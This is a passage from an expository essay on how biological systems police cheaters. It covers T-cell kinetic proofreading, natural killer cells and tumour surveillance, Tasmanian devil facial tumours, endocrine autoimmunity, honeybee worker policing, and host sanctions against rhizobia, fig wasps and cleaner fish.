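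Regulatory T cells restrain many of the self-reactive cells that remain. Smithsonian Magazine's *Trio of Researchers Awarded Nobel Prize for Groundbreaking Discovery of Immune Cells* reports that Mary Brunkow, Frederick Ramsdell and Shimon Sakaguchi received the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for identifying them. Regulatory T cells depend on the gene *FOXP3*. Boys who inherit a badly damaged copy usually develop severe autoimmune disease in infancy, often including diabetes.

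### Proofreading by T cells

Foreign fragments generally stay bound to a T cell's receptor longer than the body's own fragments do, but the body's own fragments are far more numerous. In 1995 Timothy McKeithan proposed that T cells use kinetic proofreading, the principle that makes protein synthesis accurate. After a fragment binds, the receptor must go through several chemical changes before it signals. *Leveraging mathematical models to predict and control T-cell activation* explains that proofreading works only if the receptor returns to its starting state whenever the fragment falls off.

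Let *k* be the rate at which a bound receptor completes each step, and *k*_off the rate at which the fragment falls off. The chance of completing one step in time is *k*/(*k* + *k*_off), so the chance of passing *N* steps is

[*k*/(*k* + *k*_off)]^*N*.

Suppose that *k* is 1, and that *k*_off is 1 for a self-fragment and 0.1 for a foreign one.

| Steps | Self-fragments that pass | Foreign fragments that pass | Ratio |
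|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 91% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 62% | 20 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 39% | 395 |

These ratios are still too low. *Light-based tuning of ligand half-life supports kinetic proofreading model of T cell signaling* (Tischer and Weiner, 2019) states that a T cell can respond to one to ten foreign fragments on a cell that displays 100,000 to a million of its own. If ten foreign fragments and 100,000 self-fragments each bind once, five steps let through about 6 foreign fragments and 3,100 self-fragments. Slowing each step to *k* = 0.1 raises the ratio to about 5,000, but only 3% of the foreign fragments then pass. Adding steps or slowing them therefore reduces false alarms but causes more misses.

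Experimenters had long tested this idea by altering the fragments, but a fragment that binds for longer also withstands more pulling, and T cells may respond to force. Tischer and Weiner used light to change the binding time separately from the force. They gave a laboratory line of T cells an artificial receptor that binds LOV2, a light-sensitive protein. Blue light makes LOV2 detach, so they could shorten its binding half-life from 10 seconds to about half a second without altering either protein.

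Longer binding also means that more receptors are occupied at any moment. To allow for this, Tischer and Weiner compared cells exposed to a little LOV2 in dim light with cells exposed to a lot of it in brighter light. When the same number of receptors were occupied, the cells with longer binding signalled more strongly. At equal occupancy, the signal rose roughly as the binding time to the power of 2.7, so a tenfold difference in binding time would produce about a 500-fold difference in signal. In practice the longer-lived fragment would also occupy about ten times as many receptors, which probably accounts for the paper's figure of about 5,000. Tischer and Weiner estimated that T cells need a difference of at least 10,000-fold, so proofreading explained much of the cells' discrimination but not all of it.

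In *Optogenetic control shows that kinetic proofreading regulates the activity of the T cell receptor*, Yousefi, Günther and colleagues (2019) attached part of a plant's light-sensing system to the T-cell receptor itself. They also found that binding time determined whether the cells responded, with a threshold half-life of about 8 seconds. Both experiments used artificial binding partners in a cell line, so they show that T cells can proofread but not how sharply the cells distinguish between real fragments.

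### How well T cells discriminate

Biologists had believed that T cells discriminate almost perfectly. In early experiments with mouse receptors, fragments that seemed to bind only three to five times more weakly failed to activate T cells even at 100,000 times the concentration. Pettmann, Huhn and colleagues (2021), in *The discriminatory power of the T cell receptor*, doubted the binding measurements. Measuring weak binding normally requires high concentrations of receptor, but the receptors then tend to clump, which can make the binding look stronger than it is. The team avoided the need for high concentrations by using an antibody to estimate how many correctly folded MHC molecules were available to bind.

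Pettmann and colleagues described how well T cells discriminate between fragments with an exponent, *α*. If a fragment binds *m* times more weakly, a T cell needs *m*^*α* times as much of it to respond equally. If binding is five times weaker, the cell needs 5 times as much at *α* = 1, 25 times at *α* = 2 and about 2 million times at *α* = 9. The early mouse data implied an *α* of about 9. Pettmann and colleagues measured about 2 for two human T cell receptors, and got 2.0 when they combined published data on many others. Most other kinds of receptor they examined had an *α* of 1 or less, so T cells do discriminate unusually well.

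Their results were consistent with proofreading that has about 2.7 steps and a total delay of 2.8 seconds. They propose that the number of steps isn't whole because the receptor may briefly keep one of its changes after the fragment falls off. The surrounding proteins also affect *α*. It was only 1.1 when they presented fragments alone on a plastic plate, but rose above 1.5 when they added a protein that binds one of the T cell's accessory receptors.

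In *Murine T-cell receptor OT-I exhibits imperfect discrimination between foreign and self-antigens*, Huhn, Kutuzov and colleagues (2025) re-examined the mouse receptor behind the most striking early result. A fragment that had seemed to bind three times more weakly than the receptor's usual target bound about 100 times more weakly. One of the mouse's own fragments bound 115 times more weakly. At *α* = 2, a T cell would need about 13,000 times as much of that fragment as of the usual target to respond equally. T cells thus discriminate less sharply than researchers had thought, but the differences in binding strength they have to detect are larger.

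*Evaluating the effects of CD8/CD4 on T cell function* argues against measuring discrimination separately from sensitivity, and says that false alarms and misses have to be assessed together. This matters because *α* describes only how much more of a weakly binding fragment a T cell needs to respond, and does not give the rate of either error.

Because T cells discriminate imperfectly, they can also react to an unusually large amount of a normal protein. Pettmann and colleagues estimate that many self-reactive receptors bind their targets 10 to 100 times more weakly than receptors for foreign fragments do. T cells with these receptors could attack a tissue that displayed 100 to 10,000 times as much of the target as usual. This may help them find tumours that overproduce a normal protein, but it also exposes healthy tissue to attack.

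### Missing self

A cancer cell can escape killer T cells by ceasing to display MHC molecules. The T cells then can't detect its altered proteins, however accurately they proofread. But losing MHC exposes the cell to natural killer cells, white blood cells that MHC molecules inhibit by binding to their receptors. In 1986 Klas Kärre and colleagues injected mice with lymphoma cells. The original cells grew into tumours, while variants that had lost most of their MHC mostly failed to grow, a difference that depended on natural killer cells. Kärre called the absence of MHC "missing self".

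Missing MHC isn't enough by itself to trigger an attack. Human red blood cells have almost no MHC, yet natural killer cells leave them alone. Natural killer cells also respond to activating molecules, and they attack when activation outweighs inhibition. Cells display some of these molecules when they are infected or their DNA is damaged. Natural killer cells also adjust to the body they develop in. In mice born without normal MHC, they tolerate the animal's other cells.

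Suppose a tumour cell can display any fraction *m* of the normal amount of MHC, that T cells detect it with probability 0.9*m*, and that natural killer cells independently detect it with probability 0.9(1 − *m*).

| MHC displayed | T cells alone | Natural killer cells alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Half | 45% | 45% | 70% |
| None | 0% | 90% | 90% |

A cell facing only one of the detectors can escape completely by going to one extreme in how much it displays. If it faces both, its best option is to display half the normal amount, and it still has a 70% chance of being detected. A second detector with the same blind spot as the first would not help in this way, because a cell hidden from one would also be hidden from the other.

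Tumours can still evade both killer T cells and natural killer cells. People usually have up to six versions of the MHC molecules that display protein fragments to killer T cells, and each version holds different fragments. A tumour can lose only the version that displays its altered protein and keep the rest, which may still inhibit natural killer cells. It can also lose the molecules that activate these cells.

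### Evidence that the immune system removes tumours

The idea that the immune system routinely destroys early tumours is about a century old. It lost support in the 1970s, when Osias Stutman found that mice born without a thymus developed no more tumours than normal mice after exposure to a carcinogen. But those mice still had natural killer cells and some T cells.

In 2001 Vijay Shankaran, Robert Schreiber and colleagues injected a carcinogen under the skin of normal mice and mice without the gene *Rag2*. Lymphocytes need this gene to assemble their receptors, so the mice without it had no working T cells or B cells (which make antibodies). After 160 days, 30 of the 52 mice without *Rag2* had tumours, compared with 11 of the 57 normal mice.

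Schreiber's group then transplanted tumours from both normal mice and mice without lymphocytes into normal mice. All 17 tumours from normal donors grew, but the recipients rejected 8 of the 20 from donors without lymphocytes. So the tumours that had developed in normal mice were those that lymphocytes had failed to remove. The group called this process immunoediting and divided it into three stages. The immune system first eliminates many abnormal cells, then holds some of the survivors in check, and finally loses control of variants that it can't detect or kill.

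In 2007 the same group found evidence for the middle stage. Some mice that had received a low dose of carcinogen carried small, stable lumps, and tumours grew when the experimenters removed T cells and blocked an immune signalling protein. The immune system may also keep cancer cells dormant in people. Two patients who received kidneys from the same donor developed melanoma from the donor's cells, 16 years after surgeons had removed her melanoma. Immune-suppressing drugs probably allowed dormant cells to grow.

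*Novel perspectives on extracellular vesicles in autoimmune diseases* describes tumour surveillance as widely accepted, citing the higher rate of cancer in people and mice with weak immune systems. In people, the increase is greatest for cancers caused by viruses and for some skin cancers, while breast and prostate cancer become little or no more common. Part of the protection therefore comes from controlling viruses.

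These experiments are good evidence that detection restrains cheating cells, but they do not show that a body needs detection for its cells to cooperate. Mice without lymphocytes still develop from a single cell into working animals, and most of their cells cooperate for months. Close relatedness between cells and the controls inside them are enough for that. Immune surveillance then reduces the number of mutant cells that form tumours.

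### A tumour that spreads between animals

In 1996, biologists first noticed a facial tumour that passes between Tasmanian devils when they bite one another. All these tumours descend from the cells of a single devil. Their spread is surprising because a contagious tumour should be easier to detect than an ordinary one. Its cells come from another individual and can carry different MHC molecules. T cells usually attack such tissue strongly, which is why transplant recipients take immunosuppressive drugs.

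Ågren and colleagues attribute the tumour's spread to the low diversity of MHC among devils, which would make the tumour look less foreign. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since devils reject skin grafts from one another. In 2013 Hannah Siddle and colleagues found that the tumour cells display almost no MHC on their surface. The cells still have the genes needed to display MHC, but these are largely inactive. An immune signal called interferon-gamma can switch them on again.

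Many of the cells in a second contagious tumour, first seen in 2014, do display MHC molecules. The ones they display most are either common among the devils the tumour infects or of a kind that varies little between individuals. Low MHC diversity may therefore explain more about the second tumour than the first.

Natural killer cells should attack the first tumour because it lacks MHC. Devils appear to have these cells, and stimulated immune cells can kill the tumour in the laboratory. It's unclear why this rarely happens in the wild. The tumour may lack molecules that activate natural killer cells, or keep others that inhibit them. A few wild devils have recovered, some with antibodies against the tumour's MHC. Ågren and colleagues note that devils seem to be evolving resistance.

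### Autoimmunity and false alarms

In autoimmune disease, the immune system damages healthy parts of the body. Inhibitory signals called "checkpoints" normally limit this damage by stopping T cells from attacking, but tumours often exploit them. Cancer drugs that block these signals let T cells attack more tumour cells, but also more healthy ones. *Toxicity in the era of immune checkpoint inhibitor therapy* reports that patients given these drugs can develop inflammation of the thyroid or pituitary gland, or diabetes.

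*Endocrine Autoimmune Disease as a Fragility of Immune Surveillance against Hypersecreting Mutants* (Korem Kohanim, Tendler, Alon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that some self-reactive T cells have a useful function. In several glands, mutants that exaggerate a signal can multiply and release too much hormone, like the mutant beta cells in Karin and Alon's model. The paper suggests that these T cells remove the mild mutants that survive the toxic upper limit in that model, by killing cells that display more hormone-related fragments than their neighbours.

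Such mutants must arise often. A thyroid contains about 10 billion hormone-producing cells. At one error per billion nucleotides per division, any particular mutation should occur about ten times while the gland develops. At least 45 different mutations can overactivate the receptor that controls thyroid cells, so about 450 such mutants should arise in every person.

In their model, *u* is the factor by which a mutant exaggerates the signal, and *γ* is the rate at which T cells kill normal cells, relative to natural losses. A third quantity, *n*, measures how steeply killing rises with the amount of fragment on display. While a mutant is rare, its net growth rate is

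*u*(1 + *γ*) − 1 − *γu*^*n*.

The first term represents cell division, the 1 represents natural losses, and the last term represents killing by T cells. A normal cell has *u* = 1, so its lineage neither grows nor shrinks. Korem Kohanim and colleagues found that T cells can remove every kind of mutant when *γ* = 1/(*n* − 1), which is 0.25 for *n* = 5.

| How the mutant reads the signal | Growth without T cells | Growth with T cells |
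|---|---|---|
| 0.9 times | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| 1.1 times | +0.1 | −0.03 |
| 2 times | +1 | −6.5 |

The T cells respond to a cell's display relative to the tissue average, because regulatory T cells restrain them more when the whole tissue displays more. Once mutants are common, they raise that average, so this protection fails, as does the toxic upper limit. The killing also shrinks normal tissue. In the model, when *γ* is 0.25, the tissue settles at 64% of the size it would reach without T cells, but when *γ* is 2, which represents autoimmune disease, it settles at only 11%.

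One of the hypothesis's three predictions is that the targets in these diseases should be proteins involved in making or releasing the hormone. Korem Kohanim and colleagues found this to be true of all but one of the known targets they reviewed, including the precursor of insulin in type 1 diabetes and thyroglobulin in Hashimoto's disease of the thyroid. The exception was GAD65 in type 1 diabetes. They suggest that the immune attack may begin against another target and then spread to GAD65.

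Korem Kohanim and colleagues also predict that glands which rarely suffer autoimmune attack should often contain mutants that release too much hormone. This fits the parathyroid glands, whose hormone raises blood calcium. They rarely suffer autoimmune attack, but as many as one in 50 women past menopause has overactive parathyroids, often because of such mutants. The explanation they give is that killing too many healthy cells and missing mutants do different amounts of harm in different glands. Losing parathyroid cells lowers blood calcium, which is lethal at about 1.3 times below normal, whereas high calcium is lethal only at 2 to 2.5 times above. Too much insulin is more dangerous than too little because it lowers blood glucose, which is lethal at about 1.7 times below normal but dangerously high only at about 2.8 times above. T cells should therefore raise more false alarms among beta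 cells, which make insulin, than among parathyroid cells.

The remaining prediction is that healthy people also have the self-reactive T cells, and they do. One study found that the blood of healthy people contains about as many T cells able to attack beta cells as the blood of people with type 1 diabetes. Korem Kohanim and colleagues also found 30 exact matches between receptor sequences linked to autoimmune disease and sequences that many healthy people or mice share.

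Other explanations fit much of this evidence. Proteins used to make a hormone are abundant in the gland that produces it and rare elsewhere, so they would be likely targets even if the attack had no useful function. The thymus also fails to remove some self-reactive T cells, so healthy people would have some whether or not they were useful. The matching sequences covered only one of the receptor's two chains, and Korem Kohanim and colleagues did not test how many matches would arise by chance. They say their estimates of the harm from too much and too little hormone are rudimentary.

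They propose a stronger test, which is to create a few oversensitive cells in a healthy gland and see whether these cells disappear in normal animals but multiply in animals without T cells. *Insights into the Genetic and Epigenetic Landscape of Endocrine Autoimmunity* says that cells releasing too much hormone can help the immune system recognise them. This fits the hypothesis but does not show that T cells evolved to remove such cells, or that they usually do.

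### Microbes that the body tolerates

In *Redefining the Immune System as a Social Interface for Cooperative Processes*, Muraille (2013) argues that the immune system's task is to distinguish cooperators from cheats, wherever they come from. It tolerates many foreign bacteria, including those that help to digest food and keep harmful microbes out of the gut, and attacks some of the body's own cells when they become cancerous. Muraille points out that mice raised without microbes don't develop a fully mature immune system, and that animals need a working immune system to maintain a stable community of gut bacteria.

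The immune system affects which microbes live in the body, but that doesn't show that it measures how much they contribute. Much of this control doesn't distinguish helpful species from harmful ones. In the colon, for example, a dense layer of mucus keeps most bacteria, helpful or harmful, away from the cells beneath. Many immune sensors respond to molecules that harmless and harmful bacteria share, and others respond to damage. Muraille suggests redefining the "danger signals" that activate immunity as signals of selfishness, but a burn releases many of the same signals when no cheat is present.

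One cue, butyrate, is more closely related to cooperation. Some gut bacteria release it, and cells lining the colon use it as fuel. It also promotes the formation of regulatory T cells, which make the immune system less likely to attack when these helpful bacteria are active. However, neighbouring bacteria that release no butyrate can also benefit from this restraint, so it does not by itself reward contributors over cheats.

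Muraille proposes that immunity evolved under selection for symbiosis, and that animals benefit from tolerating some infections because microbes can bring new genes and partners. A simpler explanation for tolerance is that clearing a mild infection can do more damage than the infection itself. An animal would then benefit from tolerating a microbe even if the microbe never became a useful partner.

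## Policing in insect colonies and sanctions between species

The cells of an animal's body start out as clones, but most workers in a honeybee colony are only half-sisters. Workers don't mate, but in bees, ants and wasps an unfertilised egg develops into a male, so a worker can still have sons. Yet in honeybee colonies with a queen, only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. Francis Ratnieks argued in 1988 that the workers stop one another from reproducing, which biologists call worker policing.

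### Why workers would destroy one another's eggs

A male bee has one set of chromosomes, all from his mother, and passes the whole set to each of his daughters. Workers with the same father therefore share all their paternal genes and, on average, half their maternal ones, which makes them related by 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Workers with different fathers are related only through the queen, by 0.25. A son carries half of his mother's genes, so a worker is related by 0.375 to a full sister's son and by 0.125 to a half-sister's. She is related by 0.25 to the queen's sons, who are her brothers, and by 0.5 to her own. (This way of counting treats a male as having half as many genes as a female. Doubling every figure for males gives relatedness as defined for Hamilton's rule, and the comparison comes out the same.)

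If the queen has mated equally with *n* males, a fraction 1/*n* of the workers are full sisters. A worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is then

0.375/*n* + 0.125(1 − 1/*n*) = 0.125 + 0.25/*n*.

If the queen mates with one male, a worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons is 0.375, compared with 0.25 to the queen's sons, so she does better if her sisters' sons replace the queen's. With two mates, both values are 0.25. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, and at ten a worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons is 0.15. A worker that destroys another worker's egg then gains if the colony raises one of the queen's sons instead. She would gain even more by raising her own son, so the same family structure favours both laying eggs and destroying other workers' eggs.

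### Testing the prediction

Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether honeybee workers selectively remove worker-laid eggs in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989). Ratnieks describes the procedure in his lecture slides, *Male Production*. The experimenters took queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from colonies without one. They placed both kinds in cells sized for raising males, then put the comb into another colony, behind a mesh that workers could pass through but the queen could not. An hour later, many of the worker-laid eggs were gone, while queen-laid eggs remained. All 15 colonies discriminated against the worker-laid eggs.

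In experiments where researchers handled eggs and mostly put them into unrelated colonies, workers have killed about 98% of worker-laid eggs but also about half of the queen-laid ones, according to *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (2014). Policing would be wasteful if workers normally killed so many queen-laid eggs, but the handling and transfer may have raised the rate. In the 2014 experiments, queen-laid eggs stayed where the queen had put them. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers removed 9.6% of those in male cells, and the queen replaced 85% of the removed eggs within three days.

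How often workers try to reproduce is harder to measure, because other workers soon remove their eggs. In *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, Visscher (1996) used colonies in which the queen had a rare version of an enzyme and most workers also carried another version. Eggs carry their mother's enzyme at first, so some worker-laid eggs were identifiable. When he collected male eggs every two hours, 8 out of 413 could not have been the queen's, compared with 4 out of 1,549 in overnight collections. Workers removed about 2.6% of the remaining worker-laid eggs each minute, which would halve their number every 27 minutes. From these figures, he estimated that workers lay about 7% of male eggs, though anything from 4% to 14% would fit his data. Only about one worker in 10,000 lays them, or three or four in a colony of 35,000.

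Policing can be worthwhile even when cheats are uncommon. On these figures, workers would lay about 70 of every 1,000 male eggs and the queen 930. Policing workers remove nearly all of the 70 and, at an error rate of 9.6%, about 89 of the queen's, so they destroy more legitimate eggs than illegitimate ones. But the queen soon replaces about 76 of the 89, and an egg has used very little of the colony's food. A false alarm does so little harm that even a fairly inaccurate test would be worthwhile. Workers accept larvae from worker-laid and queen-laid eggs equally, so an egg that survives until it hatches is safe from policing. If they discriminated against larvae, each mistake would waste days of feeding.

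### What policing workers sense

The workers respond to something about the egg, so they do not have to identify the worker that laid it. Ratnieks suggested that the queen marks her eggs with a pheromone, a chemical signal. As of 2009, nobody had conclusively identified this signal in honeybees, according to *Ant Queen Egg-Marking Signals*.

The cue is better understood in the common wasp. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* (Oi, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes how the chemicals that indicate a fertile queen also mark her eggs, so workers can recognise and destroy eggs without the mark. Juvenile hormone affects both fertility and the production of these chemicals. If one hormone controls both, a worker can't easily start producing the chemicals without changing her physiology in other ways.

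Ants partly learn which eggs to accept. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* reports an experiment in which groups of workers lived for nine weeks with queen-laid eggs, worker-laid eggs or no eggs. At the start, at most 4% of worker-laid eggs survived a day in any group. By the end, 77% survived among ants used to worker-laid eggs, compared with 24% among ants used to queen-laid eggs and 18% among ants kept without eggs. Learning lets workers adjust to their own colony's eggs, but if enough worker-laid eggs survive, workers may start accepting them.

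### Comparisons between species

*Why do some queen bees eat their worker bee's eggs?* (2006) reports that researchers at the University of Lausanne compared 50 species in 2004 and found no sign that workers police more in species whose queens mate with several males. Workers would be expected to do so if relatedness explained policing. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) gives the alternative explanation that workers stop one another from laying because this makes the colony more efficient, regardless of whose sons are closer relatives.

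In 2006, Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks assembled data on 109 species of ants, bees and wasps and found strong support for the idea that relatedness helps explain policing. Workers policed in all 7 species where they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only 7 of the 34 where they were not. Workers' sons made up on average 0.14% of males in 15 species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% in 75 species where workers were more closely related to one another's sons. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for similarities due to shared ancestry.

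Relatedness is only part of the explanation. Workers police in seven species where relatedness gives them no advantage in doing so, so efficiency or something else must favour it there. Even where workers would gain by replacing the queen's sons with their sisters' sons, the queen still produces most of the males. One reason is that queens police too, as they did in 30 of the 34 species where relatedness gives workers no reason to. Ratnieks points out that a queen can eat workers' eggs effectively in a small nest but not in a honeybee colony of up to 50,000, whereas the number of workers who could police grows with the colony.

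A test within one species would be more convincing, because species differ in many ways besides mating. Some Saxon wasp queens mate once and others more often. Kevin Foster and Ratnieks reported in 2000 that workers policed only in colonies where the queen had mated with more than one male. But in 2011 Wim Bonckaert, Wenseleers and colleagues concluded from a study of the same species that the colony's stage of development explained the pattern. The textbook example of workers adjusting their policing to relatedness is therefore doubtful.

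Policing also seems to discourage workers from laying eggs. Across nine species of wasp and the honeybee, fewer workers lay eggs in species where policing destroys a larger share of workers' eggs. In honeybee colonies that have lost their queen, policing normally stops, and 5 to 24% of workers develop active ovaries. But the queen and her brood also inhibit workers' ovaries directly, so the absence of policing is not the only difference in those colonies.

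Colonies can also suppress cheating without identifying individual cheats. Ågren and colleagues describe a conflict over which female larvae become queens. In some stingless bees, larvae determine their own fate. About a fifth of the females develop into queens, far more than the colony can use, and workers kill the surplus as soon as they emerge. Honeybee workers avoid this waste by raising future queens in special cells, so ordinary larvae cannot become queens.

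Policing also evolved late in insect societies. Ågren and colleagues report that a physically distinct worker caste seems to have evolved only in species whose queens mated with one male, so that workers were closely related to the offspring they helped to raise. Mating with several males evolved later and reduced relatedness. High relatedness therefore seems to have given rise to these societies, and detecting cheats helps to maintain those in which relatedness has since fallen. This evidence does not support the broader claim that cooperation always depends on detecting cheats.

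### Anarchic workers and parasitic lineages

Roughly one honeybee colony in 1,000 to 10,000 is anarchic, meaning that many workers reproduce successfully although a queen is present. *Anarchy in the UK* (Châline, Ratnieks and Burke, 2002) describes one such colony in Widnes, England, where young males were found in a part of the hive that the queen could not enter. Genetic tests showed that at least 95 of 96 males from there were workers' sons. At least 19 workers had produced them, and these workers had at least eight different fathers. In two Australian colonies studied earlier, the daughters of a single father had produced most of the workers' sons.

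Barron, Oldroyd and Ratnieks (2001), in *Worker reproduction in honey-bees (Apis) and the anarchic syndrome*, call anarchy a counterstrategy against policing. Anarchic colonies show that workers can gain by laying when policing fails. Anarchy is rare, which suggests that it also harms the colonies where it occurs and so limits its own spread.

Workers of the Cape honeybee, from southern South Africa, can be much more destructive cheats. They can lay female eggs without mating, because two products of meiosis fuse to restore a double set of chromosomes. Martin, Beekman and Wossler (2002), in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*, report that after beekeepers moved Cape bees north in 1990, into the range of another subspecies, Cape workers entered the colonies there and laid eggs that escaped policing. The host workers fed the offspring, which became egg-laying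 parasites too. The host colony eventually loses its queen and dies or abandons its nest, and the parasites move on to other colonies. An anarchic worker's sons can carry her genes out of the colony only by mating, but the Cape parasites reproduce as a lineage of near-clones that can outlive each host colony, like the contagious tumours of Tasmanian devils.

Relatedness gives Cape bee workers little reason to police each other, because they are as closely related to worker-laid eggs as to queen-laid ones. In *A non-policing honey bee colony (Apis mellifera capensis)*, Beekman, Good and colleagues (2002) transferred both kinds of egg into three Cape colonies with queens and found that one of them did not police at all.

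Policing can also continue when a colony has no queen's eggs left to protect, which makes every removal a false alarm. A colony that loses its queen and can't replace her normally stops policing and raises a last batch of males before it dies. *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony (Apis mellifera)* describes a colony in which 12.6% of workers had active ovaries, but policing workers destroyed all their eggs. Eight weeks later, a second queenless colony made from the same mother colony did the same, which suggests a genetic cause.

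### Root bacteria

Kinship cannot sustain cooperation between species. Peas, beans and soybeans, for example, house bacteria called rhizobia in small root swellings known as nodules. The bacteria convert nitrogen gas into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them. A plant usually houses several strains at once, so a strain that converts little nitrogen could save energy and still be fed, because the other strains supply the plant.

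In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues turned normal soybean rhizobia into cheats by replacing the air around the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen that contained almost no nitrogen for the bacteria to fix. Whether they did this to whole root systems, half of a plant's roots or single nodules, the bacteria that could not fix nitrogen reproduced about half as much as those that could. The non-fixing nodules also seemed to receive less oxygen, which the bacteria need for respiration. Bruger and Waters describe limiting poor nitrogen fixers' supply of oxygen and nutrients as a form of policing.

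The bacteria in the two treatments were the same strain, so the plant must have responded to the nitrogen itself, or to something that changes with its supply, rather than recognising a cheating type. A cheat can't pass a test like this by resembling a cooperator, because it has to deliver nitrogen. A plant using this test also punishes bacteria that are unable to supply nitrogen, as those in the argon were.

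The experiment compared normal fixation with almost none, but strains that fix a moderate amount are more common in the field. In 2021 Annet Westhoek and colleagues gave pea plants combinations of three strains that differed in how much nitrogen they fixed but were otherwise nearly identical. Nodules with the intermediate strain grew large and healthy when the alternative strain fixed nothing, but were small and pale when the alternative fixed more. The plant reduced the carbon supply to these small nodules before the nodules differed in size, and they later contained fewer living bacteria.

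Westhoek and colleagues think the plant compares a signal of each nodule's nitrogen output with a signal of its own overall nitrogen supply. If so, no fixed level of contribution counts as cheating. One plant can favour a strain that another plant sanctions, depending on the strain's competitors.

### Fig wasps

A fig is a hollow structure lined with tiny flowers. A female fig wasp enters it, lays eggs in some of the flowers and dies inside. Her daughters mate there and carry pollen to another tree. In some species the wasps pollinate passively, with pollen that sticks to their bodies. In others they collect pollen and place it on the flowers, which takes time and energy that a cheat could save.

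In 2010 Charlotte Jandér and Allen Herre compared wasps with and without pollen in six pairs of fig and wasp species. In every fig species with active pollinators, wasps without pollen left fewer offspring, because the trees dropped many unpollinated figs or fewer larvae developed in the figs that remained. Fig species with passive pollinators imposed no such sanction. In the wild, wasps without pollen occurred only among active pollinators, and they were rarer where the host's sanctions were stronger.

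The tree responds to whether a fig has been pollinated, but not to which wasp pollinated it. Jandér and colleagues found in 2012 that one fig species sanctioned whole figs rather than individual flowers, so a wasp without pollen could escape if another wasp brought pollen to the same fig. The sanction is therefore precise when only one wasp usually enters each fig, but when several do, it rewards them as a group.

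### Cleaner fish

Cleaner fish eat parasites from the skin of larger fish, called clients, but the common cleaner wrasse prefers the clients' protective mucus. Eating mucus is cheating, and the client can feel the bite. Ågren and colleagues report that bitten clients are less likely to return to the same cleaning station. As with the pea plants, the response depends partly on the alternatives. Redouan Bshary's field studies found that clients whose range includes several stations tend to go elsewhere after poor service, while those with only one often chase the cleaner.

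In 2005, Bshary and Alexandra Grutter tested whether either response would change a cleaner's behaviour. They offered cleaners plates of fish flakes and prawn, which the cleaners preferred. Whenever a cleaner ate prawn, they either pulled the plate away, like a fleeing client, or chased the cleaner with it. After six learning trials, the cleaners ate significantly more flakes. The threat of losing a meal can therefore deter a cleaner from cheating.

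A client can detect cheating when a cleaner bites it, but to avoid that cleaner later, it must remember the individual or its station. Other partnerships also involve this kind of memory. For example, a bumblebee that finds too little nectar may leave a plant and remember not to return.

### Whether the cheats gain and the punishment evolved to stop them

In 2016 Christina Riehl and Megan Frederickson reviewed the evidence from animal societies and concluded that both cheating and punishment are probably rarer than biologists suppose. Uncooperative animals usually left fewer offspring than cooperative ones, even when nothing punished them. Where cheating did seem to benefit the cheats, it often did so only while they were rare, which limited cheating without punishment. Riehl and Frederickson also questioned whether apparently punitive behaviour evolved to limit cheating, since some of it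 may have evolved before the cooperation it is supposed to protect. For example, when experimenters made subordinate banded mongooses breed without the dominant females, other mongooses killed the pups. A dominant female could benefit from killing a rival's young whether or not the group cooperated.

Similar doubts apply to partnerships between species. Glen Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues argued in 2010 that many supposed sanctions are general responses that plants would have even if no partner cheated. For example, a plant grows more roots in a fertile patch of soil than in a poor one, and sending more food to a productive nodule may be the same response. In 2012 Maren Friesen combined results from many experiments with legumes and found that the rhizobia that helped their hosts most also tended to reproduce most. Rhizobia that help less and also reproduce less are poor partners, not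 cheats, by the relative-fitness definition of Jones and colleagues.

But Friesen's result has two possible explanations. Helpful bacteria might do better because a healthy plant feeds all its nodules well, or because the plant penalises less helpful bacteria. A successful sanction removes the advantage of cheating, so measuring fitness while the sanction is working can't show whether cheats would gain without it.

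To answer the sceptics, researchers would need to show that the cheats arise in nature, that they gain when the response is absent, and that the response removes that gain. They would also need some sign that the response evolved because of this effect, such as finding that related species that face no cheating lack the response.

| Case | Do cheats arise in nature? | Do they gain if unopposed? | Does the response remove the gain? | Did it evolve for that purpose? |
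|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee workers | Yes | Yes, in anarchic colonies | Yes, almost entirely | Probably |
| Fig wasps | Yes, though rarely | Probably, by saving time and energy | Yes, less so in shared figs | Probably |
| Cleaner fish | Yes, often | Yes, at least in the short term | Partly | Uncertain |
| Root bacteria | Poor nitrogen fixers do | Uncertain | Yes, in experiments | Disputed |

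The evidence for policing is strongest in honeybees, although biologists have proposed other reasons why workers remove eggs. Workers may remove worker-laid eggs for hygiene, if those eggs are less likely to hatch. Four comparisons of hatching rates conflict on whether they are, and an experiment in which biologists killed both queen-laid and worker-laid eggs found that workers use cues other than whether an egg is alive. Ågren and colleagues suggest that some policing may be a by-product of competition, because a laying worker that eats a rival's eggs makes room for her own. This may be true of some wasps, but so few honeybee workers lay eggs that they could hardly do most of the policing.

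For figs, the comparison between species matters most, because if dropping unpollinated fruit were only a general trait of plants, figs with passive pollinators should do it too. For cleaner fish, it is clearer that cleaners gain from cheating than how their clients' response originated, since almost any animal will move away from something that bites it.

Rebecca Batstone, Frederickson and colleagues published a more direct test with rhizobia in 2020. They let the bacteria evolve for a year with five genetic types of a small legume, which differed in how strongly they favoured better strains. If the plants' choosiness kept the bacteria cooperative, the choosiest plants should have ended up with the most helpful bacteria. Instead, the bacteria became more beneficial to the type of plant they had evolved with, however choosy it was, although a year may be too short for effective cheats to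 evolve.

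## Forged signals and corrupt enforcers

A plant that feeds its root bacteria according to how much nitrogen they supply is hard to deceive. Many other enforcers respond instead to a cue that usually accompanies cooperation, such as the chemicals on a queen wasp's eggs. Selection then favours cheats that copy the cue and enforcers that can tell the copy from the original. Enforcers can cheat too, especially if their power over others protects them from punishment.

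### When a false signal spreads

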